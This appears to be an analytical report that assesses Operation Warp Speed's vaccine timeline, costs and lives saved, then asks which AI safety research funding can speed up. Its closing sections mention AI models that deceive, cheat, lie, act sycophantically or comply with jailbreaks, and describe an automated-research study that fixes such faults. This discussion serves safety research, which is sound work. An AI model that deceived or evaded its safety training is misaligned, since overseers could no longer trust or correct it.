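Researchers could have avoided this wait by giving volunteers the virus on purpose. They already run such human challenge trials for influenza, malaria, typhoid and cholera. In *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (March 2020), Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed using one in place of the usual phase 3 trial.

Researchers would first find a dose of virus that infected most unvaccinated volunteers without making them sicker than a natural infection would. They would then give about 100 healthy people aged 20 to 45 either the vaccine or a placebo, wait for immunity to develop, isolate them, and expose them all to the virus. If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 other people, including the elderly, would receive it in an ordinary safety study. Eyal and his co-authors thought this could save several months.

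*A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* (Berry, Berry and colleagues, 2020) tested that estimate in simulations. It compared a challenge trial of 250 people with a 30,000-person trial that allowed early looks at the data, both starting on 1 August 2020 with a vaccine that was 50 percent effective. The result depended mostly on how long researchers needed to prepare the virus and the facilities. With 30 days of preparation, the challenge trial led to a licence about a month sooner and prevented about 1.1 million infections and 8,000 deaths in the United States. With 90 days, it was about a month slower and led to roughly as many additional deaths as the faster version had prevented. If the virus was spreading slowly, however, the challenge trial was about a month faster even with 90 days.

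The estimates of lives saved are probably too high because they are based on 10 million vaccinations a day, about three times the rate at which companies were releasing doses in March 2021. The simulations also underestimated the speed of ordinary trials. The fastest simulated trial of any kind took 221 days to reach a licence, while Pfizer's large trial led to an emergency authorization in 137. One reason is that Berry and colleagues allowed 120 days for preparing and reviewing the application, whereas Pfizer had its authorization 33 days after the monitoring committee saw the results.

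A challenge trial would have saved Pfizer at most about five weeks, even if everything had been ready on 27 July. Two injections, a week for immunity to develop and two weeks of observation would have given an efficacy result in early September. But the company would still have needed two months of safety follow-up, so it could not have applied for authorization before mid-October.

The main ethical objection to human challenge trials for Covid-19 was that researchers would be giving people a potentially fatal disease with no reliable treatment, whereas a volunteer who becomes seriously ill in a typhoid trial can take antibiotics. Eyal and colleagues replied that society already lets informed adults take risks for others, as volunteer firefighters and living organ donors do. Young, healthy people also faced a fairly low risk. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19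 human challenge studies*, cites early Chinese data showing that about 1 percent of infected young people went to hospital and 0.03 percent died. For 100 infected volunteers, these rates imply about one hospital admission and a 3 percent chance of a death. A later estimate, for carefully screened volunteers, put the risk of death at 1 in 250,000. The argument from consent is weaker for lasting illness, because nobody in early 2020 could tell volunteers how common it was.

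Eyal and colleagues also argued that many volunteers would catch the virus anyway, so a challenge trial would add little to their risk. They therefore wanted to recruit in places where the virus was spreading quickly. But ordinary trials also finish quickly in those places, so a challenge trial saves the least time where the argument about risk is strongest.

Scientists also had practical objections. A vaccine that protects healthy 25-year-olds may not protect the elderly, and regulators might not accept such limited evidence. Eyal and his co-authors proposed comparing antibody levels across age groups, but nobody yet knew what level was protective. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, added that a possibility of faster vaccines was not enough to justify the risk, and that there had to be some expectation that the trial would lead to vaccines and that people would receive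 them.

Ordinary trials finished before any challenge trial. Operation Warp Speed had chosen its vaccine candidates and paid for factories without waiting for challenge data, and the autumn wave caused enough infections for the ordinary trials to produce results. The National Institutes of Health and Johnson & Johnson each prepared a virus for challenge trials, but neither ran one during the pandemic.

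Only the United Kingdom ran a COVID-19 human challenge study. In early 2020, its government commissioned a group to prepare the study, according to *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*, and supported it with more than $45 million, according to *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform*. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* reports that volunteers entered the study between 6 March and 8 July 2021. By then, several countries had been vaccinating their populations for months.

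*Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge*, by Killingley, Mann and colleagues, describes a trial in which researchers put a small dose of virus into the noses of 36 healthy people aged 18 to 29. They started with groups of three and planned to give the first ten volunteers an antiviral drug as soon as tests confirmed an infection. Eighteen people became infected, or 53 percent of the 34 in the main analysis. Sixteen of them had mild or moderate symptoms, and nobody had a serious adverse event. But twelve had a disturbed sense of smell, and five still did after 180 days.

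The study showed that researchers could infect young volunteers without serious short-term harm, though 18 infections are far too few to rule out rare complications. It was the preparatory stage, which Eyal and his co-authors had expected to take several weeks, and it tested no vaccine. The infection rate was well below the 90 percent that Berry and colleagues had assumed for unvaccinated volunteers. At the study's rate, their simulated trial would have had about 27 infections in its placebo group instead of 45, and so would have provided less evidence about the vaccine.

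A challenge model that is ready before an epidemic could still be valuable. Berry and colleagues recommended preparing one as a hedge against the first vaccines failing, the same reasoning that justified building factories early.

### The work done before 2020

The eleven-month count begins with the virus's genetic sequence. By then, scientists had spent decades solving the problems that would otherwise have stopped an mRNA vaccine.

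The mRNA strand breaks down quickly in the body, has trouble entering cells and can trigger inflammation. In 1993, according to *mRNA-based vaccines and therapeutics*, researchers found the first evidence that an mRNA-based drug could work against influenza in mice, and the FDA approved the first mRNA products about three decades later. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that changing one of the strand's building blocks reduced the inflammation. Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines use a change of this kind. Other scientists developed the tiny fat particles that protect the strand and carry it into cells.

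Companies were already running human trials of mRNA vaccines delivered in lipid nanoparticles when the pandemic began. In January 2020 CureVac reported that two small doses of a rabies vaccine of this type had produced protective levels of antibodies in every recipient, according to *Lipid Nanoparticle Delivery Systems to Enable mRNA-Based Therapeutics*. Pfizer and BioNTech had been working together on influenza vaccines since 2018.

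The design of the spike protein also relied on earlier research. The spike changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and the most useful antibodies recognise the shape it has before fusion. The protein tends to flip into the later shape on its own. In 2017 a team that included Barney Graham and Jason McLellan reported a way to prevent this in the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome. They replaced two of the protein's amino acids with proline, which is stiffer. The same change worked for the new virus, and *An Appraisal of the Current Scenario in Vaccine Research for COVID-19* describes its use in the vaccine that Pfizer chose.

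Developers facing an unfamiliar kind of virus, or one that known methods don't work against, should not expect to repeat the eleven months. Scientists have spent a great deal of money looking for an HIV vaccine since the 1980s and still don't have one. All six Operation Warp Speed companies told GAO that earlier experience with their platforms had supported key steps they would normally carry out for each new vaccine.

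Steadier funding would probably have shortened the three decades of mRNA research, although nobody can say by how much. Karikó struggled for years to win grants, and interest in coronavirus vaccines faded after the SARS outbreak of 2003 ended.

### From warehouses to arms

When development becomes faster, delays in the remaining steps matter more. A month lost in distribution adds less than 1 percent to a ten-year project but 9 percent to one that takes eleven months.

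The American vaccination campaign started slowly, and in January 2021 GAO reported that it had fallen short of expectations. States often did not know how many doses they would receive or when, which made it hard for local health departments and clinics to plan. Pfizer's vaccine was also awkward to handle because clinics had to keep it between −80°C and −60°C, use it within five days of moving it to an ordinary refrigerator, and dilute it before injection.

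By 27 March the government had distributed 180.6 million doses, and people had received 147.8 million of them. The remaining 33 million or so equaled roughly ten days of production at that month's rate. Some were probably in transit or already booked for appointments, so vaccine supply was again a major limit.

Much of the early delay was avoidable. In September 2020, three months before the first authorization, GAO urged the health secretary to set a time frame for a national distribution plan. Officials could have done more of this planning during the trials, just as manufacturers prepared their factories then. But no plan could have removed the gap between doses or the time the body needs to respond. The first Americans vaccinated outside the trials received their first dose on 14 December and did not reach one week after their second until 11 January 2021, exactly a year after the virus's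 sequence became public.

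## How much time did the programme buy, and was it worth the price?

By almost any estimate, the vaccines were worth far more than they cost. Operation Warp Speed itself is harder to value, because Americans would have received some of those vaccines without it. The programme bought the time between when they got their doses and when they would otherwise have got them.

### What the programme cost

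The two departments' commitments grew from $13 billion at the end of 2020 to at least $20 billion by 14 March 2021, according to GAO. GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022) gives a total of at least $29.8 billion by 30 September 2021. All three figures cover development, manufacturing and the purchase of doses. The last also includes supplies and services such as vials and syringes, but leaves out one distribution award that GAO could not find in the federal procurement database.

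Awards made from March to June 2020 mostly paid for development, including trials, and those made from July to December mostly paid for manufacturing or doses. After that, the government largely bought more of what it had already ordered. By October 2021 it had contracts for 1.7 billion doses, including 1.2 billion from the three companies with vaccines in use. Americans had received only about 560 million doses by the end of March 2022, according to *Estimating the impact of vaccination on reducing COVID-19 burden* (Sah, Vilches and colleagues, 2022).

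The $13 billion is closer than the $29.8 billion to what the extra speed cost, because the larger figure includes more doses that the country would have bought anyway. Even the $13 billion includes hundreds of millions of doses.

### How many lives did the vaccines save?

The best-known estimate of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented comes from Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*. They fitted an epidemic model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, then reran it without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination had prevented 14.4 million deaths by 8 December 2021 based on officially reported deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths, the number above what would be expected in a normal year.

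John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues later estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 2.5 million deaths from 2020 to 2024, with a range of 1.4 million to 4.0 million. That is one death prevented for every 5,400 doses, HealthDay (2025) reported. Watson's higher estimate works out at one for every 280 doses.

The gap arises partly because Watson's first year covered the period when few people had any immunity, while many later doses went to people who were young or had already been infected. In *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) point to two further differences. Watson's group used excess deaths, and it counted people whom vaccination protected indirectly by slowing the spread of the virus. But these two choices explain only part of the gap. Direct protection made up 79 percent of Watson's higher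 estimate. If the same share applies to the lower one, vaccination still directly prevented about 11 million deaths, more than four times Ioannidis's total.

Most of the disagreement must therefore be about how many people would have caught the virus, how many of those would have died, and how well the vaccines protected them. UnHerd (2025) objected that all such studies assume vaccines save lives and so are bound to find that they did. That is true of the models, but the assumption came from evidence, including Pfizer's trial, in which almost no vaccinated people had severe cases.

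Watson's assumption about behaviour probably makes the estimate too high. The simulated world without vaccines has the same lockdowns and reopenings as the real one, although many governments reopened because their populations had been vaccinated. Without vaccines, they would probably have kept restrictions for longer, and people would have been more careful. Fewer people would have died than in the simulation, but more schooling and work would have been lost.

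Benjamin and colleagues used Watson's results to compare the world's spending on the vaccines with their benefits. They put the cost of development and delivery at $79.4 billion, including $42.7 billion in advance purchase agreements and $14.1 billion of companies' own money. They estimated the benefits at $6.4 trillion to $64 trillion, depending on how one values a life. Savings from avoided medical care and lost work alone came to about $790 billion, ten times the cost. Even if Watson's figures were eight times too high, these savings would still have exceeded the cost.

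None of this measures the value of Operation Warp Speed, because Benjamin and colleagues compared the vaccines with having no vaccines for a year, which nobody thinks would have happened without the programme.

### What would each company have done?

| Company | Main help from the programme | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | A purchase guarantee, and priority for supplies from December 2020 | Authorization at about the same time, possibly with fewer doses that winter |
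| Moderna | Money for trials, factories and doses | A later trial, a smaller supply, or both |
| Janssen | Money for trials, factories and doses | A similar vaccine, perhaps later, because its parent company could pay |
| AstraZeneca | A large US trial and an order for doses | Little change for Americans, since the FDA never authorized it |
| Novavax | Money for trials, factories and doses | Slower development, but no change to the first year of US supply |
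| Sanofi/GSK | Money for trials, factories and doses | No change to the first year of US supply |

The answer depends mostly on Moderna. The company had other sources of money, since it raised more than $1 billion by selling shares in May 2020 and already had funding from HHS. Without Operation Warp Speed, BARDA and the National Institutes of Health would still have existed and might have gone on paying for Moderna's trials. They would have been less likely to commit $1.2 billion to its doses in August 2020, or to find scarce materials and workers for it.

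In the worst case, Moderna would have delivered nothing in early 2021. Companies had released 226 million doses by 29 March, and roughly half were Moderna's. Without them, the country would have had about 113 million, the total it reached in late February, which would have put it about five weeks behind. The delay would then have grown, because at 12 million doses a week, half the March rate, the 300 millionth dose would have arrived in mid-July instead of around 20 April.

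That delay of nearly three months happens to match the economists' estimate that spending at risk moved the end of the American vaccination campaign from October to July 2021. Both figures are closer to a maximum than to a best guess. Without the programme, Moderna would probably still have delivered some doses, and Pfizer would have expanded further if it had been the only supplier. The economists' estimate also includes the effect of the companies' own early investment. A fair estimate is that the programme itself brought supply forward by one to three months, with much less effect on the date of the first injection.

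### The case that the programme was decisive

In the summer of 2020 nobody knew which vaccines would succeed, so judging the programme only by those that did undervalues it. The economists gave Pfizer's vaccine a 22 percent chance of success. If it had failed, the United States would have depended on Moderna and Janssen, whose trials and factories were ready because the government had paid for them early.

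The programme also saved time by reducing practical and administrative delays. GAO reported that government teams met each company daily in the autumn of 2020 to find out what was holding it up. The teams delivered protective equipment to trial sites and brought trailers to sites that needed more room. One company got lipids, bags and filters ahead of other customers. Defense officials said that direct access to senior leaders cut the normal time for processing contracts by months.

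Those claims are plausible, but no one can confirm them from the government's own records. A good schedule identifies the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. When GAO examined the programme's schedule in June 2021, it found no valid critical path. About 41 percent of the unfinished activities lacked a needed link to another activity. Extending one manufacturing study in the schedule from 72 days to 300 did not change the vaccine's expected completion date. GAO's review came a year after the main decisions, and the 2020 schedule may have been better. Even so, anyone estimating how many days a particular action saved has to rely on the people who took it.

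### The case that the vaccines would have come anyway

Much of the year's speed came from things the programme did not pay for: earlier research on mRNA, Moderna's head start, Pfizer's own money and the autumn wave of infections. Once Pfizer had enrolled enough volunteers, the FDA's two-month safety rule set the earliest date the company could apply, whatever the government spent.

Other countries' experience supports this view, at least for the first dose. A rich country could get its first doses if it ordered a vaccine and its regulator authorised it. The United Kingdom began vaccinating on 8 December 2020, six days before the United States. Its Vaccine Taskforce had ordered Pfizer's vaccine in July and paid nothing towards its development. Canada started on 14 December and the European Union on 27 December.

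By the end of March 2021, the United Kingdom had given roughly 50 doses for every 100 people and the United States about 45, while Canada and the European Union had each given around 15. Canada had ordered more doses per person than almost anyone, but it had little capacity to make them at home. The European Union signed with Pfizer only in November 2020, four months after the American and British orders. Britain's lead owed much to AstraZeneca's vaccine, and the government had paid for part of that vaccine's development and manufacturing in advance. Britain is therefore a poor example of a country that did well without at-risk spending.

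Some of the American and British advantage came only from being ahead in the queue. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of early money from the effect of having domestic factories, because the two governments spent much of the money building them.

The sceptics are right that the programme had little effect on when the first vaccine arrived in December 2020. They are mostly wrong about the spring of 2021, because the programme considerably affected how quickly the country had enough vaccine.

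### What was a month worth?

In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Juan Camilo Castillo and his co-authors, several of them from the group that had advised governments, calculated that capacity for another billion courses a year would let the world finish vaccinating more than four months sooner and bring benefits of $576 to $989 per course. That is roughly $145 billion to $250 billion for each month saved. The estimate is worldwide and covers capacity added after the first factories were running, so it doesn't give the value of a month to Americans.

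Studies of single countries show more clearly how many lives depend on timing. In England, 200 people a week were dying of COVID-19 at the end of March 2021, and the model in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 variant fitness and the impact of interventions in England* predicts 2,000 a week without vaccination. In Brazil, vaccination saved about 58,000 people over 60 in its first seven months, and an earlier start could have saved 47,000 more, according to *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme*. In Rio de Janeiro, starting ten days earlier and vaccinating about 25 percent faster would have prevented some 15,000 deaths, and a 30-day head start about 32,000, according to *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths*. The Brazilian figures come from a severe wave and would be too high for a quieter month.

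The English result gives a rough value for a month in the United States, which had vaccinated at a similar pace. A difference of 1,800 deaths a week, scaled up to the American population, is about 46,000 deaths a month. Dividing that by eight, the ratio between Watson's higher estimate and Ioannidis's, gives a sceptical figure of about 6,000.

The value of those lives is just as uncertain. Benjamin and colleagues used an American value of about $10.5 million per death prevented, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. But most of the people the vaccines saved were old. The Washington Times (2025) reported that people aged 60 or over accounted for 90 percent of the lives saved in Ioannidis's estimate. Counting only the years of life gained gives a much lower value. As an alternative, Benjamin and colleagues tried a world average of $41,000 per year of life. At about 13 years per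 death prevented, after discounting future years, each death prevented is then worth about $0.5 million.

| Deaths prevented per month of earlier supply | Value of each | Value of one month | Value of three months | Time saving that repays $29.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | $0.5 million | $3 billion | $9 billion | 10 months |
| 46,000 | $0.5 million | $23 billion | $69 billion | 39 days |
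| 6,000 | $10.5 million | $63 billion | $189 billion | 14 days |
| 46,000 | $10.5 million | $483 billion | $1.4 trillion | 2 days |

Saving three months fails to cover the cost only on the most pessimistic assumptions. Even those results understate the case for the programme, because the table attributes the whole $29.8 billion to speed, as if the country would otherwise have bought no vaccine, and leaves out every benefit except preventing deaths. The economists' lower estimate of US economic losses is $150 billion a month, and recovering 5 percent of that for three months would close the gap in the worst row.

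The programme was almost certainly worth its price, but how far its benefits exceeded that price depends on assumptions that differ by a factor of more than 100. If it saved only a month, this conclusion is less certain, and someone who doubts both the estimated number of deaths prevented and the value placed on preventing them could reasonably conclude that the government overpaid.

### Price, patents and public trust

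Critics complained that taxpayers paid twice, first for the research and then for the doses. Moderna's vaccine was still a bargain in 2021 at roughly $19 a dose, including development, and months of haggling would have lost the government more than it saved. The complaint is stronger for later years. When Moderna and Pfizer began selling directly to American insurers and pharmacies in autumn 2023, they set list prices above $100 a dose. The government had taken much of the early risk without securing any limit on what Americans would pay later. A cap would have taken little time to negotiate with Moderna, which needed the money, though Pfizer could have refused one.

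The dispute over patents is about who should have been allowed to make the vaccines. Officials signed "other transaction agreements" with five of the six companies. These contracts are generally exempt from the usual procurement rules, including the Bayh-Dole Act, which gives the government certain rights over inventions it has funded. Watson and colleagues wanted companies to share patents and know-how more quickly, so that poorer countries could make their own doses. Defenders of the companies reply that patents did not limit supply in 2021. Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but no rival factory soon began producing its vaccine. Emergent, a contractor, failed even with help from the vaccines' owners.

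That reply is convincing about patents but much less so about know-how, which a company can withhold without going to court. The government could have required companies to train other manufacturers as a condition of funding. It did get some return on its own research in 2023, when Moderna paid $400 million for a licence to the method federal researchers had helped develop for stabilising the spike protein.

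Another objection is that the programme undermined trust in the vaccines. Its name came from science-fiction space travel and a president promoted it in an election year, which made people suspect that officials had rushed the vaccines. Surveys by the Pew Research Center give this some support. The share of American adults who said they would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September. But it rose to 60 percent by late November, after the companies had announced their results, and nearly 70 percent of eligible Americans were fully vaccinated by March 2022. The FDA's public insistence on two months of safety data probably helped restore trust.

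Officials admitted to GAO that they could have prepared the public better for the unpredictability of vaccine production. GAO had also warned that the flexible contracts could reduce transparency, since agencies did not accurately record all the money they spent through them. Neither failing saved much time. It is hard to say how much the speed itself damaged trust, because attitudes to the vaccines soon followed party lines, and the same people might have rejected a vaccine that took five years.

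### Has the method worked again?

The programme's record on treatments was weaker. It bought antibody drugs from Regeneron and Eli Lilly before the FDA authorized them in November 2020. The drugs helped some patients, but clinics had to give them by infusion soon after infection, and many doses sat unused that winter. New variants later made both drugs ineffective. The most useful early discovery, that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saves lives in severe cases, came in June 2020 from RECOVERY, a British trial that enrolled thousands of patients across ordinary hospitals. Many American trials were too small to settle anything because they were poorly organised, a problem that buying drugs in advance did not solve.

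In April 2023 the Biden administration announced Project NextGen, a $5 billion attempt to repeat Warp Speed's approach. It aimed to develop longer-lasting antibody treatments and vaccines that would block infection, for example through the nose, or protect against many coronaviruses at once. By the middle of 2025 it had produced no authorized vaccine. The science was harder than Warp Speed's, because nobody knew what immune response in the nose would be enough and a new product had to improve on vaccines that already worked. Buyers were also no longer desperate. But the project was never fully tested. The Trump administration ordered some of the work to stop in early 2025, and in May HHS announced $500 million for a different platform, based on whole inactivated viruses.

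On 5 August 2025 HHS went further and announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that the vaccines did not protect well against infections of the upper airway. They do little to prevent mild infection for long, particularly with newer variants, but that is a poor reason to abandon the platform. Their main benefit has always been preventing severe disease, and the speed of redesigning an mRNA vaccine matters most when a new virus appears.

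The cancellations also affect the cost of the next programme, because a company that has watched the government drop its projects over a change of policy will ask for more money in advance or stronger protection if the work stops. HHS had already cancelled Moderna's contract for a pandemic influenza vaccine in May 2025. That December the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine development, agreed to contribute up to $54 million to the vaccine's final trial.

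## Which AI safety research can money and computing power speed up?

Several writers have called for an Operation Warp Speed for artificial intelligence. Some want more capable AI systems sooner, while others want faster progress in AI safety research, which looks for ways to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of that research concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want.

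### Who wants a Warp Speed for AI?

In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye called for an AI system that could fit ten years of machine-learning progress into one. The government would define the goal, set the tests for reaching it, fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing power and guard against foreign spies. Laye was certain that this would work within a year, but he gave no evidence for that date. His plan also has no counterpart to Warp Speed's phase 3 trials or the FDA, because its tests would measure the system's capability, not its safety.

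The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes a crash programme for safety. Among other tasks, it would bring together the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants to speed up selected technologies, especially those that help defenders more than attackers. It calls Operation Warp Speed an example of "defensive acceleration". The institute gives the program too much credit for Pfizer's vaccine, but its main argument doesn't depend on that. Companies tend to neglect work that mostly benefits the public, and the institute estimated that only about $100 million a year was spent on technical research into AI misuse and misalignment.

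Its collection of proposals, *The Launch Sequence*, had grown to 17 projects by May 2026, ten for science and seven for security. The security projects include automatically repairing widely used open-source code, protecting AI systems from theft by foreign states, and using military-led teams of attackers and defenders to test American models for hidden bad behaviour. Few of the 17 deal directly with alignment. In January 2026 the institute invited more proposals. It pays authors $10,000 for each one it publishes, introduces them to donors and helps them find someone to run the project.

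The institute also wants to cut the time researchers spend waiting for money. American scientists can wait up to 20 months for a grant, and lead investigators spend almost half their time on grant paperwork. The institute recommends fast grants and "other transaction" contracts, the flexible kind that Operation Warp Speed used with most of its vaccine companies.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, has published two more detailed plans. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, proposes a consortium of government, companies and universities, led by two federal research agencies. Companies would contribute computing credits and model access, and get early use of the results. A fellowship costing about $40 million a year would support young researchers and recruit others to hand out small, fast grants. Kraprayoon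 thinks agencies could start by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research money to security and reliability.

The other plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would enlarge the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The centre's funding was about $10 million a year in mid-2025. The larger centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, and would employ 80 to 150 technical staff.

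By the summer of 2026, staff at the Institute for Progress were also considering when to slow AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest setting thresholds for when AI systems that do AI research become dangerous. Past a threshold, they would have governments encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. They aren't sure the benefits of such a policy would outweigh the harm, but it would give safety researchers computing power they could not otherwise buy.

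### Work that divides, and work that doesn't

Extra money saves time only if people can do the work side by side. The table sorts safety research by how well it divides.

| Work | What money can buy | Waiting it removes | How well it divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running known experiments on more models | Computing time, access to models | Queues for processors and permissions | Very well |
| Building evaluations | Engineers, specialists, datasets, secure computers | Waiting for a few experts to write and check every test | Well |
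| Replicating results | Engineers, computing time, the original models and data | Months or years before anyone tries to repeat a finding | Very well |
| Pursuing rival research directions | Salaries, grants, computing time | Waiting for one approach to fail before trying the next | Well, if the approaches differ |
| Finding the right question | Time for experienced researchers | Delays from paperwork and other duties | Poorly |
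| Building theory on earlier theory | Long-term salaries, mathematical assistance | Gaps in funding, some routine calculation | Poorly |

Experiments are easiest to run in parallel when researchers have already decided what to measure. If a laboratory has a test for deception and wants results from 50 models, it can test all 50 at once. One useful tool is the "model organism", an AI model in which researchers deliberately produce bad behaviour to study it, as biologists study fruit flies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls these models a testing ground for iteration, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Once a model organism exists, many teams can try different remedies on it at the same time.

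Access to models can matter as much as money. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a company may refuse to release them for commercial or security reasons. In that case, a grant can speed up the work only if it comes with an agreement like the one Kraprayoon proposes.

The portfolio formula applies to rival research directions as it did to vaccine candidates. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more exciting directions than researchers. But ten projects that share a mistaken assumption can all fail together, as six vaccines against the spike protein could have.

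Theory is harder to divide among teams because one result often determines what the next question should be. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is trying to define AI safety precisely and then design systems that provably meet the definition, as cryptographers did for secure communication. It expects the definitions and designs to develop together, since a new design may suggest a better definition and an impossibility proof may force researchers to restate the problem. A second team can't start on the restated problem until the first has found that proof.

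### How much do more researchers help?

Economists often describe the diminishing returns with a simple formula. If N researchers work at the same time, their combined rate of output is proportional to:

N^λ

If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers produce ten times as much. If λ is 0.5, they produce only 3.2 times as much, because some duplicate each other's work and all spend more time coordinating. Finishing a project s times faster takes s^(1/λ) times as many people.

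| λ | Output from ten times the people | People needed to double the speed | Total labour cost at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 2 times | Unchanged |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 16 times | 8 times |

Suppose a project would take ten researchers five years, at $300,000 each per year, for a total of $15 million. If λ is 0.5, forty researchers would finish in two and a half years and cost $30 million. The extra $15 million saves 30 months, at $500,000 per month. That is cheap by the standards of the vaccine programme, provided that money can speed up the project at all.

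About 100 people were working full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model in 2018, and about six times as many were by 2025, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* If λ is 0.5, the formula implies that this growth would make research roughly 2.4 times as fast.

That number is unreliable because λ is very hard to measure. The economist Charles Jones included it in a 1995 model of growth alongside a second unknown, how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. Suppose the number of researchers in some field has grown by 4 percent a year for decades and its knowledge by 2 percent. λ could be 0.5, with ideas no harder to find than before, or it could be 1, with each idea becoming twice as hard to find whenever knowledge doubles. Both explanations fit the past equally well, but if a government suddenly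 hired ten times as many researchers, the first predicts that this would multiply output by 3.2 and the second by 10. λ is even harder to measure for alignment because the field is young and has no agreed measure of output.

The formula also has no upper limit. With a λ of 0.5, it implies that a million times as many researchers would produce a thousand times as much, even if every experiment took a month and each depended on the last. This matters little for a grant programme that doubles the size of a field, but it matters a great deal for forecasts in which AI systems supply millions of extra researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers limits on parallel work that would slow such an explosion of research, and stricter ones that would prevent it. It adds that AI researchers could speed up research through more than their numbers.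 They might quickly develop better judgement about which experiments to run, or developers might make them think more differently from one another than human colleagues do.

### Soares and the need for serial time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long worked on alignment theory, argued in 2022 that the most important work is the kind that money speeds up least. In his toy model, alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four lines of thought, each of which takes 25 consecutive years.

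If AI with general human-level ability is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Suppose a method could complete all 900 divisible person-years at once, but would also bring this AI forward by two years. Only 24 years would then remain for work that takes 25. Soares therefore rejects the common defence that research is worthwhile if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.

He also thinks that talented alignment researchers don't "stack". A strong newcomer usually starts a new line of research instead of helping to finish an existing one, so a team four times as large doesn't finish in a quarter of the time. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* quotes his examples of serial work, which are Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Both seem to have required one person to think about a problem for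 years.

The numbers in the toy model are invented, and nobody knows whether alignment contains a line of thought that takes 25 years or two. Some researchers doubt that the hardest part is theoretical. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough, told Transformer that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, since models improve gradually. If he is right, experiments matter most, and those are easy to run in parallel. But Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, said the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models aren't yet superhuman. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that none of the current remedies for models that cheat and lie is reliable yet. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working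 on a theoretical alternative in case today's methods fail.

A more direct reply to Soares is that automated researchers could shorten the work that has to be done in sequence. Hiring 50 people doesn't shorten a 25-year line of thought, but an AI system that did the same thinking 50 times faster would finish in six months.

But AI systems will probably become useful for capability research at about the same time as for safety research, as *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* points out. If both kinds of research in the toy model go 50 times faster, the theory takes 26 weeks and the dangerous system arrives after 27. The theorists still finish first, but people now have one week to check the theory instead of one year, and they read no faster than before. Automation helps with the serial problem only if developers use it more for safety than for capability, or if they slow down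 capability work.

### What AI agents have already done

The best evidence on automated safety research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in language models, one at a time. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

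For each fault, a group of agents first surveyed the published research. Five more agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained a small model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the model on three to five standard tests, called benchmarks. The agents shared their results and tried again.

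The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

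Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

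For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten faults. They had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours of searching to get ahead. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the human proposals.

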